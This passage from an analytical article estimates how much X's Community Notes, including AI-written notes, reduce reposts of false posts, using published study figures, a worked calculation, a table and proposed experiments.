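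Mantzarlis' data cannot show what share of false posts on Meta's platforms got a note, because they omit failed notes and false posts that nobody noted. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, said in March that Meta had promised to publish data comparable to X's. Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis about its plans.

### Notes that later disappear

A note can stop being displayed if later ratings lower its score. Chuai and colleagues' 2024 version covers 44,664 notes that had reached "Helpful" status. In data downloaded in June 2024, 70% still had that status and the other 30% had fallen back to "Needs More Ratings". None had become "Not Helpful".

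The researchers describe the status of notes as highly stable. That is true of notes in general, since most never leave "Needs More Ratings", but readers lose three in ten of the notes that are displayed, which is considerable. Some of those notes may have been wrong and rightly removed. Others may have been accurate but voted down by the poster's supporters, as happened with the note about Jacqueline Kennedy. The figures do not show how many notes fall into each group.

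Withdrawals also affect estimates of how well notes work. Chuai and colleagues counted a post as noted from the first time a note appeared, even if the note later vanished. Some later reposts therefore probably came from people who never saw the note, so a note that stays up may reduce reposts by somewhat more than 61%.

### The total effect on false posts

The effect of notes on the spread of all false posts depends on three quantities:

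total reduction = share of false posts with a note × share of reposts still to come × reduction in those reposts

Suppose 1,000 false posts would each get 1,000 reposts without a note, or one million in total. If 7% of them get a note, as in NewsGuard's sample, that is 70 posts. If each note appears after half of the reposts have happened and cuts the rest by 62%, each noted post loses 310 of its remaining 500 reposts. Together, the 70 posts lose 21,700 reposts, or 2.2% of the million.

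The table shows how this result changes with the timing and number of notes. It keeps the reduction after the note at 62%.

| Reposts that happen before the note | 7% of false posts get a note | 20% get a note | 50% get a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 9.9% | 24.8% |

The top row is close to the average in Slaughter and colleagues' results, which imply that about three quarters of reposts came before the note. The middle row matches their fastest quarter of notes. The bottom row is similar to the case where a note appears about two hours after the post. Chuai and colleagues simulated that case and estimated that a noted post would lose 52.3% of its reposts, compared with 49.6% under the assumptions here.

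The calculation assumes that noted posts are as popular as other false posts. This was roughly true among posts with proposed notes in the 2024 version, where those with a displayed note made up 15% of posts and 15% of reposts. If notes went mainly to the most widely shared false posts, the total effect would be larger.

A different calculation from the published data gives a similar result. If notes prevented an average of 430 reposts on each of 36,082 noted posts, they prevented about 15.5 million reposts. Without notes, all the posts in the study would have had about 447 million reposts, so notes reduced the total by roughly 3.5%. The reduction across all false posts on X was probably smaller, because the study includes only posts for which someone proposed a note.

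### What AI-written notes could add

The total effect grows in proportion to the number of false posts with a note. X reports that it showed 86% more notes a day in the year after it began allowing AI to write them. If every extra note had gone to a false post that would otherwise have had none, the 2.2% in the example would rise to 4.0%. The real gain is probably smaller, because AI notes seem to have replaced some human ones.

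AI writers can also save time, but their notes still have to be rated. R Street found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to get a verdict after being written, so even if a bot wrote its note the moment a post appeared, about half of the reposts would come before the note was shown. The note would prevent about 31% of the post's reposts, twice the current average but far less than a note shown at two hours could prevent. Any further improvement would have to come from faster ratings.

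Notes may work better on copies of a false post than on the original. Slaughter and colleagues mention that X automatically attaches some notes to other posts with the same image or link. If someone posts a copy after raters have approved the note, the copy could have the note almost from the start and lose up to 62% of its reposts. But this would not help with the first post to spread a new claim.

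More and faster notes would also make mistakes more harmful. Readers respond to a displayed note whether or not it is right, so a mistaken note on a true post presumably reduces that post's spread.

The estimates of spread above come from notes written by people, because the data end in June 2023 and June 2024, more than a year before X admitted its first AI writer. The main studies of AI notes measured ratings and how often the notes appeared, so applying the 61% figure to AI notes assumes that readers respond to them the same way. That seems reasonable for a note with similar wording and sources, and AI notes might do slightly better if their language is simpler. Slaughter and colleagues found that the notes with the simplest language reduced later reposts by 47.4%, compared with 38.8% for the most complex.

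Researchers could test this by having an AI writer draft notes on a large set of posts and submit only a random half. They would then compare the total reposts of the two halves, including posts whose notes never appeared. The difference would measure the AI writer's effect after allowing for slow ratings, rejected notes and people who would have written a note anyway. An outside developer could run this experiment without X's help.

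The experiment would need a very large sample. In the field test by Li and Bakker, 13.1% of AI notes were shown to the public. If each of those reduced its post's reposts by 15%, total reposts in the two halves would differ by only about 2%. X's program submits about 40,000 notes a month, so the company could run the experiment far more easily than anyone else.

A second experiment would isolate readers' response to the notes themselves. X could delay a random selection of rater-approved AI and human notes by a few hours, then compare how much each kind reduced reposts when displayed. This would need fewer posts because every note would eventually appear. It would also mean knowingly leaving some false posts uncorrected during their busiest hours, so X would have to exclude claims that could cause immediate harm, such as false evacuation orders.
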